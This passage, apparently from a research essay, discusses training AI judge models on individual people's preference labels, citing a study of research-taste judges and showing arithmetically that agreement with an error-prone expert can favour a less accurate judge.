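A judge can learn a person's taste in research from that person's labels. *TIGER* (2026) trained 27B Qwen models to predict which research ideas a particular person would prefer. Two judges, each trained on one PhD researcher's labels, matched their own researcher on 77% and 80% of pairs and the other researcher on about 75%. Judges trained on labels from AI models matched the two researchers on only 46% to 67%. Two people are a small sample, but the result supports using human labels to train a judge when people know what they want and lack only the time to label everything. Ye and Benton's story judge is a similar case, although its expert was a model.

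The premise that people can supply good enough labels holds best where the only problem is that labels are scarce, and it fails when people often misjudge the work. Suppose an expert picks the better of two research plans 70% of the time. A judge that always copies the expert would agree with the expert on every pair and be right 70% of the time. A judge that is right 90% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent of the expert's, would agree with the expert on only 66% of pairs (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3). Developers who chose the judge that agreed more often with the expert would pick the worse one.
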